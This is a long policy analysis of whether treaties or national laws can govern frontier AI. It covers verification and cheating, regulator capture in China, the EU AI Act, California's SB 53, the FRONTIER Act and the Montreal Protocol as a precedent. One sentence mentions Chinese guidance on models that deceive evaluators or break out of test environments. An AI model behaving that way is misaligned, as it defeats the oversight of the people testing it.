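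Cheating is the hardest of these problems to solve. Signing would be less risky if each side could detect a violation early enough to resume its own training before the cheater gained much. Harack and colleagues thought reliable checks on data-centre computing would take about five years of serious effort to develop, so McBride and Thierer have good reason to distrust a treaty that relied on such checks today.

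The claim that these agreements will never bind illiberal states goes too far. The Soviet Union was illiberal, yet it accepted intrusive inspections and destroyed a whole class of missiles under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, however, after accusing Russia of violating it.

A sceptic can defend either this case for staying out or the argument from profit, but each weakens the other. McBride and Thierer think the drive for technological superiority that shaped the Cold War is behind much of the work on advanced AI. If so, Richardson's k, which measures how strongly each side responds to the other's buildup, is large, and an agreement that both sides trusted would slow the race a great deal. If profit is the main driver and k is small, a foreign rival's cheating has less effect on how fast American companies go.

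### Regulators who bend

A government can intend to comply with a treaty and still fail because its regulators give in to pressure. Some treaty proposals rely on national AI regulators that are independent of politicians and can halt training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. It is hard to see how such a regulator would work in China, where regulators answer to a state led by the Communist Party and can come under pressure from ministries, provincial governments and companies.

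Local officials are a particular worry because growth and investment help their careers, and a successful AI company brings both. Something similar happened with air pollution. In the early years of the 2013–2017 national clean-air plan, local governments in the provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. This changed when the central government sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities.

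An AI treaty could break down in the same way without anyone in Beijing deciding to break it. A provincial government might, without Beijing's knowledge, help a favoured company delay an inspection or leave a training run out of a report. Foreign governments would have trouble telling this apart from deliberate cheating by the Chinese state, and might respond by restarting their own companies' training.

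China's civil nuclear industry is a more hopeful example. Its regulators are not independent of the Party either, but the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects alongside them, and most accounts treat the arrangement as a success. Perhaps a regulator can manage without much independence if its staff are competent and outsiders can check their work. But nuclear plants are much easier to find than a few hundred chips, so AI inspectors would probably depend more on honest local reports.

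Regulators in other countries have their own weaknesses. Chesterman writes that when governments have tried to apply existing antitrust and intellectual property law to technology companies, the companies' lawyers have badly outmatched the government's. A regulator that loses in court, or avoids bringing cases because it expects to lose, enforces a treaty as poorly as a regulator that takes orders from a provincial governor.

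### Powers that governments still hold

The usual reply to the sceptics is that even the richest company is subject to the law of the countries where it works. The organisers of a recent law symposium asked whether corporations and algorithms were the new sovereigns. In *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* (2026), Daugirdas answers that they are not, arguing that private actors take part in global governance only when states let them in, and that states can withdraw that permission.

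One of her examples is the International Accounting Standards Board, which professional associations from ten countries founded as a private body. By 2010 more than a hundred countries had adopted its standards. As its influence grew, so did criticism of its private character, and it came under a Monitoring Board that states controlled. Private rule-making can thus lose its independence, but accountants writing standards had far less money at stake than companies building frontier AI.

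Daugirdas's technology examples are closer to the question. The Chinese government's 2021 crackdown on digital platforms wiped about a trillion dollars off the market value of the country's technology companies. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense escalated its dispute with Anthropic by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Daugirdas stresses that the US government was willing to impose serious costs on a company that was helping to advance its own AI plans.

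Governments also have more ordinary powers, such as requiring a licence for a data centre, refusing it an electricity connection or prosecuting a company's directors. In an extreme case, a government could pass a law to seize a company's chips or take over the whole company. China and the United States did not go that far in these two cases, so the cases are evidence of what governments can do short of seizure.

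The cases are better evidence that states have power over private firms than that they want to slow AI down. The Chinese crackdown was partly an effort to crush a centre of power that might threaten the state, and the American government punished Anthropic for imposing limits that officials found too strict. Neither case is much evidence about routine supervision, either. Leaders can order a crackdown, but checking training runs requires accurate reports from many officials and companies over many years, and China's clean-air plan had trouble getting accurate reports.

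Chesterman describes China as the only country to have successfully broken up its technology companies, and suspects that the United States or the European Union would balk at the losses China accepted. The size of the losses may not be the main obstacle, since investors inflicted a very large loss on the big American companies after the third-quarter results of 2026. A government that caused a similar loss would have to defend it to voters, investors and those of its own officials who wanted the AI systems.

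## The view that national regulation must do most of the work

Only a state can license a company, inspect its data centres, fine it or close it down. A treaty can oblige governments to use these powers, but it does not give them to anyone else. Some people conclude that the most important decisions about frontier AI are domestic. Very few countries host companies able to build the most capable systems, and each of those countries could regulate its own companies without the others' agreement. People who take this view may still want a treaty, but they expect it to come later and to add less than its supporters hope.

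### What a treaty would add

Chatham House, a London foreign-policy think tank, argues that the United States, which hosts many of the largest AI companies, has no incentive to constrain them through international agreements because it can regulate them at home if it chooses.

This view is right about control over American companies, since a treaty would give Washington no power over OpenAI that it lacks today. But governments usually sign arms-control treaties to constrain the other side, and the United States might accept limits on its own companies in exchange for limits on China's. Chatham House thinks this exchange is unavailable for now, because China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. It also notes that Washington currently prefers to shield its industry from any regulation. The argument therefore explains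 why there is no treaty better than it shows that domestic law will take its place.

Political scientists have another reason to expect little from treaties. By the mid-1990s, several scholars had noticed that states mostly keep their treaty promises even though penalties are rare, and had inferred that penalties do not matter much. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom agreed that states mostly comply but disputed that inference. They argued that states often choose terms that require little more than they would have done anyway, so their record of compliance is poor evidence that they would keep harder promises.

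Downs and colleagues used "depth of cooperation" to mean how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose a country's companies would have trained models with 100 units of computing. A treaty that caps them at 95 is shallow, and their government gains little by letting them cheat. A cap of 20 is deep, and the government is much more tempted to let them cheat, so the punishment has to be heavier.

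Deep treaties are still possible. The 1987 missile treaty was one, and it included intrusive inspections, as the theory would predict. The theory is mainly a reason to be wary of AI agreements that governments sign quickly and keep easily.

Supporters of national regulation also expect it to be faster than treaty-making, and sometimes it is. California's governor signed SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, in September 2025, the same year a state senator introduced it. But the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine the developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. The US Congress still has not passed a comprehensive AI law.

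A legislature can also undo a statute quickly. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department later sued. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the state replaced the Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, says the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements.

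### What current laws require

Statutes can be shallow too, if they require only what companies already do. The table lists the main measures that apply to frontier developers, or would if enacted. None caps the computing used in training or requires a company to get permission before starting a training run.

| Measure | Standing in December 2026 | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Testing, risk reduction and disclosure, plus a power to remove a model from the market |
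| California SB 53 | In force | Disclosure and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Disclosure and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Closely related to the California and New York laws |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Bill before the House | Disclosure, outside audit and a temporary power to suspend development |
| Interim Measures on generative AI (China) | In force | Checks before public launch, and inspection of training data |
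| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (China) | Guidance | Advice, including on safety checks during training |

The EU Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act is still far less restrictive than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU's extra duties begin at ten times that amount, and a company that meets them can train a model of any size.

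The Act does avoid one weakness of ordinary treaties, because EU regulations bind companies directly and member states do not each have to pass an implementing law. This arrangement depends on courts and an executive that European governments built over decades, and the United States and China are very unlikely to create anything similar for AI.

Few frontier developers are European, so the European Commission's power over them comes mostly from their wish to sell in Europe. Chatham House observes that other countries have not copied the EU's AI rules as Brussels had hoped they would. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act. That may mean the code is working, or that it requires little they were not already doing.

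### The American states

California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

Under California's SB 53, each company writes its own plan, so the state enforces a standard that the company chose. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) records that frontier developers had already made joint voluntary commitments on safety assessments, capability thresholds and release decisions. SB 53 mainly adds a penalty for breaking published promises. The penalty is useful because it stops a company under commercial pressure from quietly dropping its plan, but it barely constrains a company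 whose plan promises little.

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar pattern. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, and members of Congress who want to override the state laws treat all three as closely related. As introduced in 2025, another California bill, SB 813, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits.

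Legislators in California and New York tried to go further. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in its first version of RAISE, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed it. Both bans applied only to releasing models, so a company could have gone on training them.

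### Washington

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office sets out three tiers of duties. Every company that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would publish reports on the model's capabilities and risks and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and have more than $50 million in revenue would also need a published safety framework and an annual audit.

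The top tier covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, puts their number at roughly five. Each would have to retain a licensed outside verifier who could access its unredacted records at any time. If the verifier found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

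The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding of danger. A company that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million a day for each violation, and its managers could be prosecuted for wilful violations.

This power comes closer to a limit on development than anything else in the table, but it is reserved for emergencies. In ordinary times, the verifier would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expected enormous benefits could pass that test even if its model remained very dangerous. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports a related worry from Bogen, who runs an AI governance programme at the Center for Democracy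 & Technology. She argues that outside testers cannot change what companies do unless regulators have other tools. OpenAI supports the bill, which is a reason to wonder how much it would restrict the company.

Other bills would do more. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress has set up a federal safety agency. Another would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on which ideas could become law.

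*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, supporters would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him, so they would have to win over about 30 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Until Congress acts, the government's voluntary reviews of new frontier models rest on an executive order that Trump signed shortly before the draft AI bill appeared in June 2026, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call.

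### Who counts as the national regulator

In a federal country, national regulation may in practice come from one of its states. California's SB 53 matters more than most state laws because several leading developers are based there. The federal government can override, or pre-empt, such laws.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since proposed to make the federal rules a minimum, so that stronger state laws would still apply. Without that change, a federal law could weaken the restraint on companies instead of adding to it.

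Technology companies want a single national rulebook. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an argument by Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association that conflicting state rules burden smaller businesses most. His association estimates that federal pre-emption of state rules would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast AI will spread and how it will affect productivity. The argument about small businesses is also weak for laws on frontier models, because very few small businesses train models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

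So far Congress has not agreed to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

The administration has also used political pressure. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, sponsored a bill that would have made large frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House told the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to try again.

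This episode is a problem for people who expect domestic law to fill the gap left by treaties. The Utah bill was mostly about disclosure, and no foreign government had a say in it, yet the White House still worked to stop it. A lack of political will can prevent strong domestic laws as well as strong treaties.

### China's rules for services

China's binding rules apply to generative AI services offered to the public on the mainland. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, says some providers must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch. Regulators can also inspect a provider's training data and algorithms. So Chinese officials have more say before a public launch than American officials do, although much of their attention goes to content and user protection.

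Framework 3.0, the Chinese document that deals most directly with losing control of AI, is only guidance from a national standards committee. It covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and it recommends that developers validate safety during training. But it gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to be in the laboratory while models are being trained.

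The binding rules apply to services offered to the public, so they are also weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Publishing the weights may not clearly count as providing a service, and the developer can do little to withdraw copies once people have them. This gap is more serious in China than it would be in a country whose developers kept their models private, because Chinese companies release many open-weight models.

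### Enforcing at home, verifying across borders

A treaty might still have some role even if national laws were strong. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) considers twenty ways of controlling AI systems after training, when customers are using them, and asks which kind of authority could make best use of each. It identifies seven as central tools for a national regulator, including licensing deployments, checking customers' identities, filtering model outputs, limiting how fast people can use a model, and switching it off. Commercial providers already have the technology for all seven, so a regulator could order companies to use it.

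International bodies have an advantage over national regulators in verification. A company can, for example, cryptographically sign a record of what its AI system did, or use secure hardware to prove which model ran. Such proof is of little use to a foreign government unless it trusts whoever checks it. Countries that set up a shared checking authority and agree to accept its findings can rely on each other's records. They can also track computing work that a company splits between several countries, which no single regulator can see in full.

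The reasoning is persuasive, but the ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person re-rated the technical readiness of seven of the twenty methods and agreed on five, but did not check which authority each method suits. Ansari also notes that the national tools work only on cooperative companies inside the country. They do not reach a foreign developer that sells nothing there, or a government running its own models.

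National enforcement needs verification as well. In an earlier study, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari found that the EU, American and British approaches all relied on companies' own figures for the computing they had used and had no independent way to check them. A chip that counted its own operations could help both national regulators and treaty inspectors. But Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years to get enough of these chips into use.

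The reported figures may matter less as companies put more computing into running their models. A model can often do better if it works on a problem for longer or tries it many times. In Ansari's illustration, extra computing at the time of use lets a developer reach a capability with 10²⁴ FLOP of training instead of 10²⁶. That developer would fall far below the threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

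Regulators are also short of money and staff. Chatham House reports that the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, less than the major laboratories spend in a week. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries' readiness to govern frontier AI and found most of them weaker on verification and compliance than on setting up institutions. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents.

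A country can fix much of this on its own by paying regulators more or charging developers for inspections. But it cannot inspect a laboratory abroad without the other government's consent, and a treaty is one way to get that consent.

### The cost of going first

The main objection to relying on national law is that a country that restrains its own companies gives foreign companies an advantage. Foreign rivals continue the restricted work, customers and engineers may move to them, and the restrained companies may shift that work to places with looser rules. Trump resists AI regulation partly for this reason, since he regards the industry as critical to global competition.

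The objection is weak against disclosure laws, because a company spending tens of billions of dollars can write a safety plan and report incidents at almost no cost. The objection is much stronger against laws that would slow development, which are also the laws that could restrain a race.

A federal law would slow all American laboratories together, so a cautious laboratory would not lose ground to its domestic rivals. It could still lose ground to foreign ones, but some advocates of slowing down argue that the leading country is far enough ahead to give up part of its lead.

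How much regulation the United States can adopt without losing its lead depends on the size of the lead and on how much the regulation slows development. Scher and colleagues estimate the lead at six months. If Chinese developers advance as fast as American ones do without regulation, an American law that slowed progress by 10 per cent would erase that lead in five years, and one that slowed it by a quarter would do so in two. On these assumptions, the United States could require careful testing without soon losing its lead, but it could not halt development for long.

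The real figures could be quite different. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so slowing the Americans might slow them too and make the lead last longer. Or they might see an opportunity and spend more. Nobody can measure the lead precisely, and companies that oppose regulation have an incentive to say it is small. The argument is also of no use to a country that is behind.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to protect the American lead while developers slow down. In a September 2026 essay, he called for pacing frontier development and for measures to block chip sales to China, prevent the theft of model weights, and restrict distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. If these measures worked, American companies could go more slowly for longer without losing their lead.

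Efforts to hold Chinese developers back could also make a later agreement harder to reach. Asked about the calls to slow down and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security, China's Foreign Ministry said that spreading threat narratives and engaging in "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such proposals by their effect on competition as well as on safety. Once the United States lost its lead, it would have to either loosen its rules or ask China to accept similar ones after years of trying to hold Chinese developers back.

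## Does an agreement need industry to gain from it? The Montreal Protocol

In 1978 the United States banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as propellants in most aerosol cans, because scientists suspected these gases of destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Japan and most of Europe did not follow. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, cite an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 per cent of the world market as a result.

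In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty that cut CFC production, and later revisions ended that production almost completely. Private companies made CFCs for profit, so the Protocol is probably the best precedent for a treaty on frontier AI. But the largest producer, DuPont, came to support the treaty and stood to make money from the chemicals that would replace CFCs. If the treaty could not have succeeded without that support, it is a much weaker precedent for AI, whose developers have no obvious replacement to sell.

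### From resistance to phase-out

By the mid-1970s, DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Manufacturers used CFCs to propel sprays, cool refrigerators, make foam and clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that CFCs rise unchanged to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives the reaction, so it can destroy more ozone. Each chlorine atom destroys 100,000 ozone molecules, according to Ogden's *The Montreal Protocol* (1988).

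DuPont and other producers paid for research, asked regulators to wait two or three years for the results, and warned that 200,000 American jobs depended on CFCs. DuPont also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health. Consumers did not wait for the research. Johnson Wax gave up CFC propellants in 1975, three years before the federal ban, and other brands followed.

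In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the rules to other uses, and DuPont helped organise a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist. The pressure eased after Ronald Reagan, who opposed environmental regulation, became president in 1981 and newer studies lowered the predicted loss of ozone to between 2 and 4 per cent. DuPont stopped looking for substitutes, having spent about $70 million on the search in the late 1970s (Falkner 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*).

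The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, reopened the question with a lawsuit in 1984. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer and so endanger public health. NRDC argued that the EPA had already reached that conclusion about CFCs in 1980 and therefore had to act. The EPA settled the case, and in May 1986 a judge approved a timetable that gave the agency until November 1987, later extended to August 1988, to decide whether to regulate.

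The court order left the EPA free to decide against regulation. But in *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions*, State Department lawyers Colson and Kennedy (1987) advised that a court would not uphold such a decision, because officials had already stated on the record that continued CFC use carried a large risk.

In 1985, British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next summer, two DuPont scientists modelled the effect of growing CFC production and found that it would significantly reduce ozone. In September 1986, the company publicly supported a treaty. DuPont said it still saw no immediate danger at current levels of emissions and asked only for a worldwide limit. It added that manufacturers could sell substitutes in volume within about five years if given the necessary incentives.

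The Protocol of September 1987 froze CFC production and then required countries to halve it by the end of the 1990s. In March 1988 a panel of scientists assembled by NASA reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* noted that the company gave no timetable. Governments then tightened the treaty twice. The table lists each step with the leading producers' position shortly before it, as described by Falkner and by Maxwell and Briscoe.

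| Agreement | Limit on CFC production in industrial countries | Leading producers beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level by 1998–99 | DuPont backed a limit on emissions but saw no case for immediate cuts |
| London, 1990 | None after 2000 | DuPont planned to stop by 2000, and Germany's Hoechst by 1995 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None after 1995 | DuPont had urged the EPA to speed up the phase-out |

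As with any treaty, states applied these limits to companies through their own laws. According to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), the agency issued rules in August 1988 that cut American production by half and let companies trade their allowances. Congress taxed CFCs in 1989 and added the full phase-out to the Clean Air Act in 1990.

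### Why DuPont changed its position

Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise the producers' financial motives. After the aerosol ban, American producers had too much capacity, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, and only a few large companies had the skill to make them. At five times the price, a producer could lose four-fifths of its sales volume and still earn the same revenue. Customers could bear the increase because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or an air conditioner. Appliance makers interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* worried more about the supply of the new chemicals than about their price.

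But nobody would buy the substitutes while CFCs were still on sale, so governments had to create the market. Joseph Glas, the director of DuPont's CFC division, saw "a tremendous market potential" because regulation was about to eliminate 70 per cent of a $3 billion business. *Du Pont*, a hostile Greenpeace paper, quotes the remark.

Although profit is a good explanation of why DuPont could accept a ban, it doesn't explain well why the company changed its position in 1986. DuPont had known about possible substitutes since the late 1970s, and its CFC business had been doing badly for just as long, yet it had spent those years resisting regulation. Profits from substitutes were also far from certain. According to MIT Technology Review's *Remembering the Montreal Protocol* (2007), DuPont estimated that it spent $500 million developing them. Electronics companies then switched to cleaning circuit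 boards with water, or found ways to avoid cleaning them, and Congress restricted some of the substitutes. Falkner concludes that the industry never had a win-win option and could only delay the rules or try to make them easier to live with.

By 1986 DuPont also faced the threat of national regulation. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine building up in the atmosphere. Maxwell and Briscoe write that one of DuPont's environmental managers and the head of the Alliance both believed strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. A treaty that bound every producer and required slower cuts was better for DuPont.

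The White House reasoned the same way. The briefing papers in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) describe it as an important American objective to spare US industry the disadvantages of the unilateral action that the Clean Air Act would require. Even the attorney general, Edwin Meese, favoured a treaty for this reason, according to NRDC's *Happy Birthday to the Ozone Layer*. Its author brought the lawsuit and has an interest in giving it credit, but government papers from the time largely support his account. European producers faced no such lawsuit and accepted a treaty later, with France's Atochem opposing it until the negotiations ended.

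The administration's economists gave it another reason to sign. They estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would prevent nearly a million deaths from skin cancer among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075, at a cost of at most $13 billion. They put the benefits at about 100 times the costs. With benefits that much larger than the costs, a government might have accepted a treaty even if its companies had expected to lose from it.

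DuPont told Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". On its own, this remark is weak evidence against the idea that industry led the way, because government officials also warned against acting alone. Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, told a House subcommittee that American controls might take the pressure off other countries to agree to a treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion* reported in March 1987. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, made a similar point at the same hearing.

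DuPont was ahead of most other producers in supporting controls, but well behind the US government until the spring of 1988, when it began to push for faster action. The government had proposed cutting world production by 95 per cent over 10 to 15 years, while DuPont wanted a limit on emissions. On 4 March 1988, after the treaty was signed, DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the science did not point to a need for dramatic cuts, but he changed his mind within three weeks.

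The ozone hole frightened the public and made inaction harder for politicians to defend. But Benedick (2005) recalled in Senate testimony that most scientists at the time of the negotiations thought the hole was an anomaly that might have natural causes. Governments agreed to the first cuts before the evidence was conclusive.

The 1988 findings affected DuPont more quickly, but Falkner points out that they did not require any particular policy. Most of the industries that used CFCs had access to the same report and kept defending the weaker limits. DuPont had spent two years preparing substitutes, so bad news about CFCs hurt it less.

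Falkner focuses more on how companies influenced the treaty after 1987. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so they relied on companies to tell them how fast a phase-out could go. Falkner calls the influence this gave companies "technological power". After Hoechst said it could stop producing CFCs by 1995, Germany pressed the rest of Europe for an early date. At the London meeting, Europe argued for a phase-out by 1997. The United States, whose main producer doubted that this was possible, insisted on 2000, and the parties agreed to that date.

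Producers won their most favourable terms on HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs do. At London, producers kept HCFCs out of the binding limits. Two years later, governments set a 2030 deadline for phasing them out, then moved it to 2020 but allowed a further ten years' supply for existing equipment. Environmental groups protested each time.

This power had limits because the companies' interests differed. Producers told governments that one CFC used to clean electronics would be especially hard to replace, but electronics companies found their own alternatives. World consumption of that chemical fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, and after that nobody could credibly tell negotiators that a phase-out was impossible.

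The order of events suggests that national law did most to start the process. The lawsuit and the EPA's plans made a treaty attractive to American producers, and the substitutes made it acceptable to them. DuPont would probably have gone on selling CFCs if it had not faced the threat of regulation. Even with that threat, it would have had strong reason to fight the EPA in court and the treaty in the Senate if there had been no substitutes.

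### Making it costly to stay out

Opponents of further regulation cited the aerosol ban as evidence against acting alone. An internal paper released by the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library (2024) argued that doing so had not reduced emissions in the 1970s and would work no better in 1987. This was too harsh, since by DuPont's account world production fell after the United States and some other countries acted, and stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983. But other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s they had cancelled out the reduction.

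A treaty could have had the same weakness on a larger scale, with production moving to countries that had not signed. To prevent this, the Protocol included non-party trade measures, which restrict trade in the controlled goods with states that have not joined. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later also stopped exporting to them. They could extend the ban to products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Non-members that could show they were obeying the limits were exempt. The ban on chemical weapons also restricts trade with non-members.

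To see what such a rule does, take a producer that earns 10 per unit under the treaty's rules and 13 outside them. If it can sell everywhere in either case, staying out always pays better. Now suppose that members and non-members cannot trade with each other, and that members hold a share *s* of the world market. A producer in a member country can sell only to that share and earns 10*s*. Outside, it can sell only to the rest and earns 13(1 − *s*). Joining pays when

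10*s* > 13(1 − *s*)

which is true when *s* is above 13/23, or about 57 per cent. When members hold 40 per cent of the market, a producer still earns nearly twice as much outside (7.8 against 4). When they hold 80 per cent, it earns less than a third as much outside (2.6 against 8).

Once membership passes the tipping point, countries still outside have a commercial reason to join. Before then, countries need another reason, such as fear of skin cancer. The Protocol could not take effect until it had been ratified by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. This guaranteed that the members would make up a large market when the trade limits began.

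Smuggling raises the tipping point. If outside producers could also sell illegally to a fifth of the members' market, members would need about 64 per cent of the total market instead of 57. In the original example, without smuggling, a country with more than 43 per cent of the market could prevent the others from reaching the tipping point by refusing to join.

It is hard to say how much the real trade limits achieved, because governments also offered money. Developing countries argued that they had not caused the problem, since industrial countries consumed more than 80 per cent of CFCs. At London in 1990, industrial countries agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and those countries got ten more years to comply. China and India joined soon afterwards. NRDC credits the fund, and the timing supports this, but both countries also had export industries that would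 have suffered outside the treaty.

### Results, smuggling and a secret return to CFC-11

Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Protocol. The UN-backed scientific assessment published in January 2023 found that countries had phased out nearly 99 per cent of the substances the Protocol controlled. If they keep to the rules, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

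Some companies and traders cheated. In the mid-1990s, American car makers estimated that 140 million vehicles still had air conditioners that ran on CFCs. The tax and the shrinking quotas had made legal supplies expensive, while factories in Russia and the developing world were still making CFCs. Smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled ones, which remained legal to trade, or declared that cargoes were bound for another country and then sold them in the United States. Customs officials in Miami reportedly ranked CFCs second only to cocaine among contraband entering the port.

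The black market shrank as governments prosecuted smugglers, old cars went to scrap and donors paid Russia to close its CFC factories. Smuggling slowed the phase-out but did not stop it, largely because fewer people each year owned anything that needed CFCs.

A more serious violation came after 2010, the deadline for all countries to end CFC production. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling much more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions after 2012 were about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, higher than before. Old foam and refrigerators could not account for the rise, so somebody had probably started making the chemical again.

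In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down where the extra CFC-11 was coming from. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded pulses of the gas when the wind blew from the Chinese mainland, and the researchers used computer models of the wind to trace these mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, an increase that accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Foam manufacturers had already told undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

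After the first reports, the Chinese government inspected foam factories, shut down illegal producers and prosecuted some of those involved. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level, and global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes below the 2014–2018 average. The timing makes enforcement the most likely cause, though the measurements alone can't prove it. Shandong and Hebei are also the provinces where officials had shielded factories from the clean-air plan. The national government had accepted the treaty, but it took foreign publicity to get it enforced in these provinces.

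Verification succeeded here because CFC-11 escapes into air that scientists in other countries can sample, so nobody needed permission to enter a Chinese factory to discover the violation. An AI treaty could not easily repeat this success, because a secret training run releases nothing comparable.

### Kigali and the next substitute

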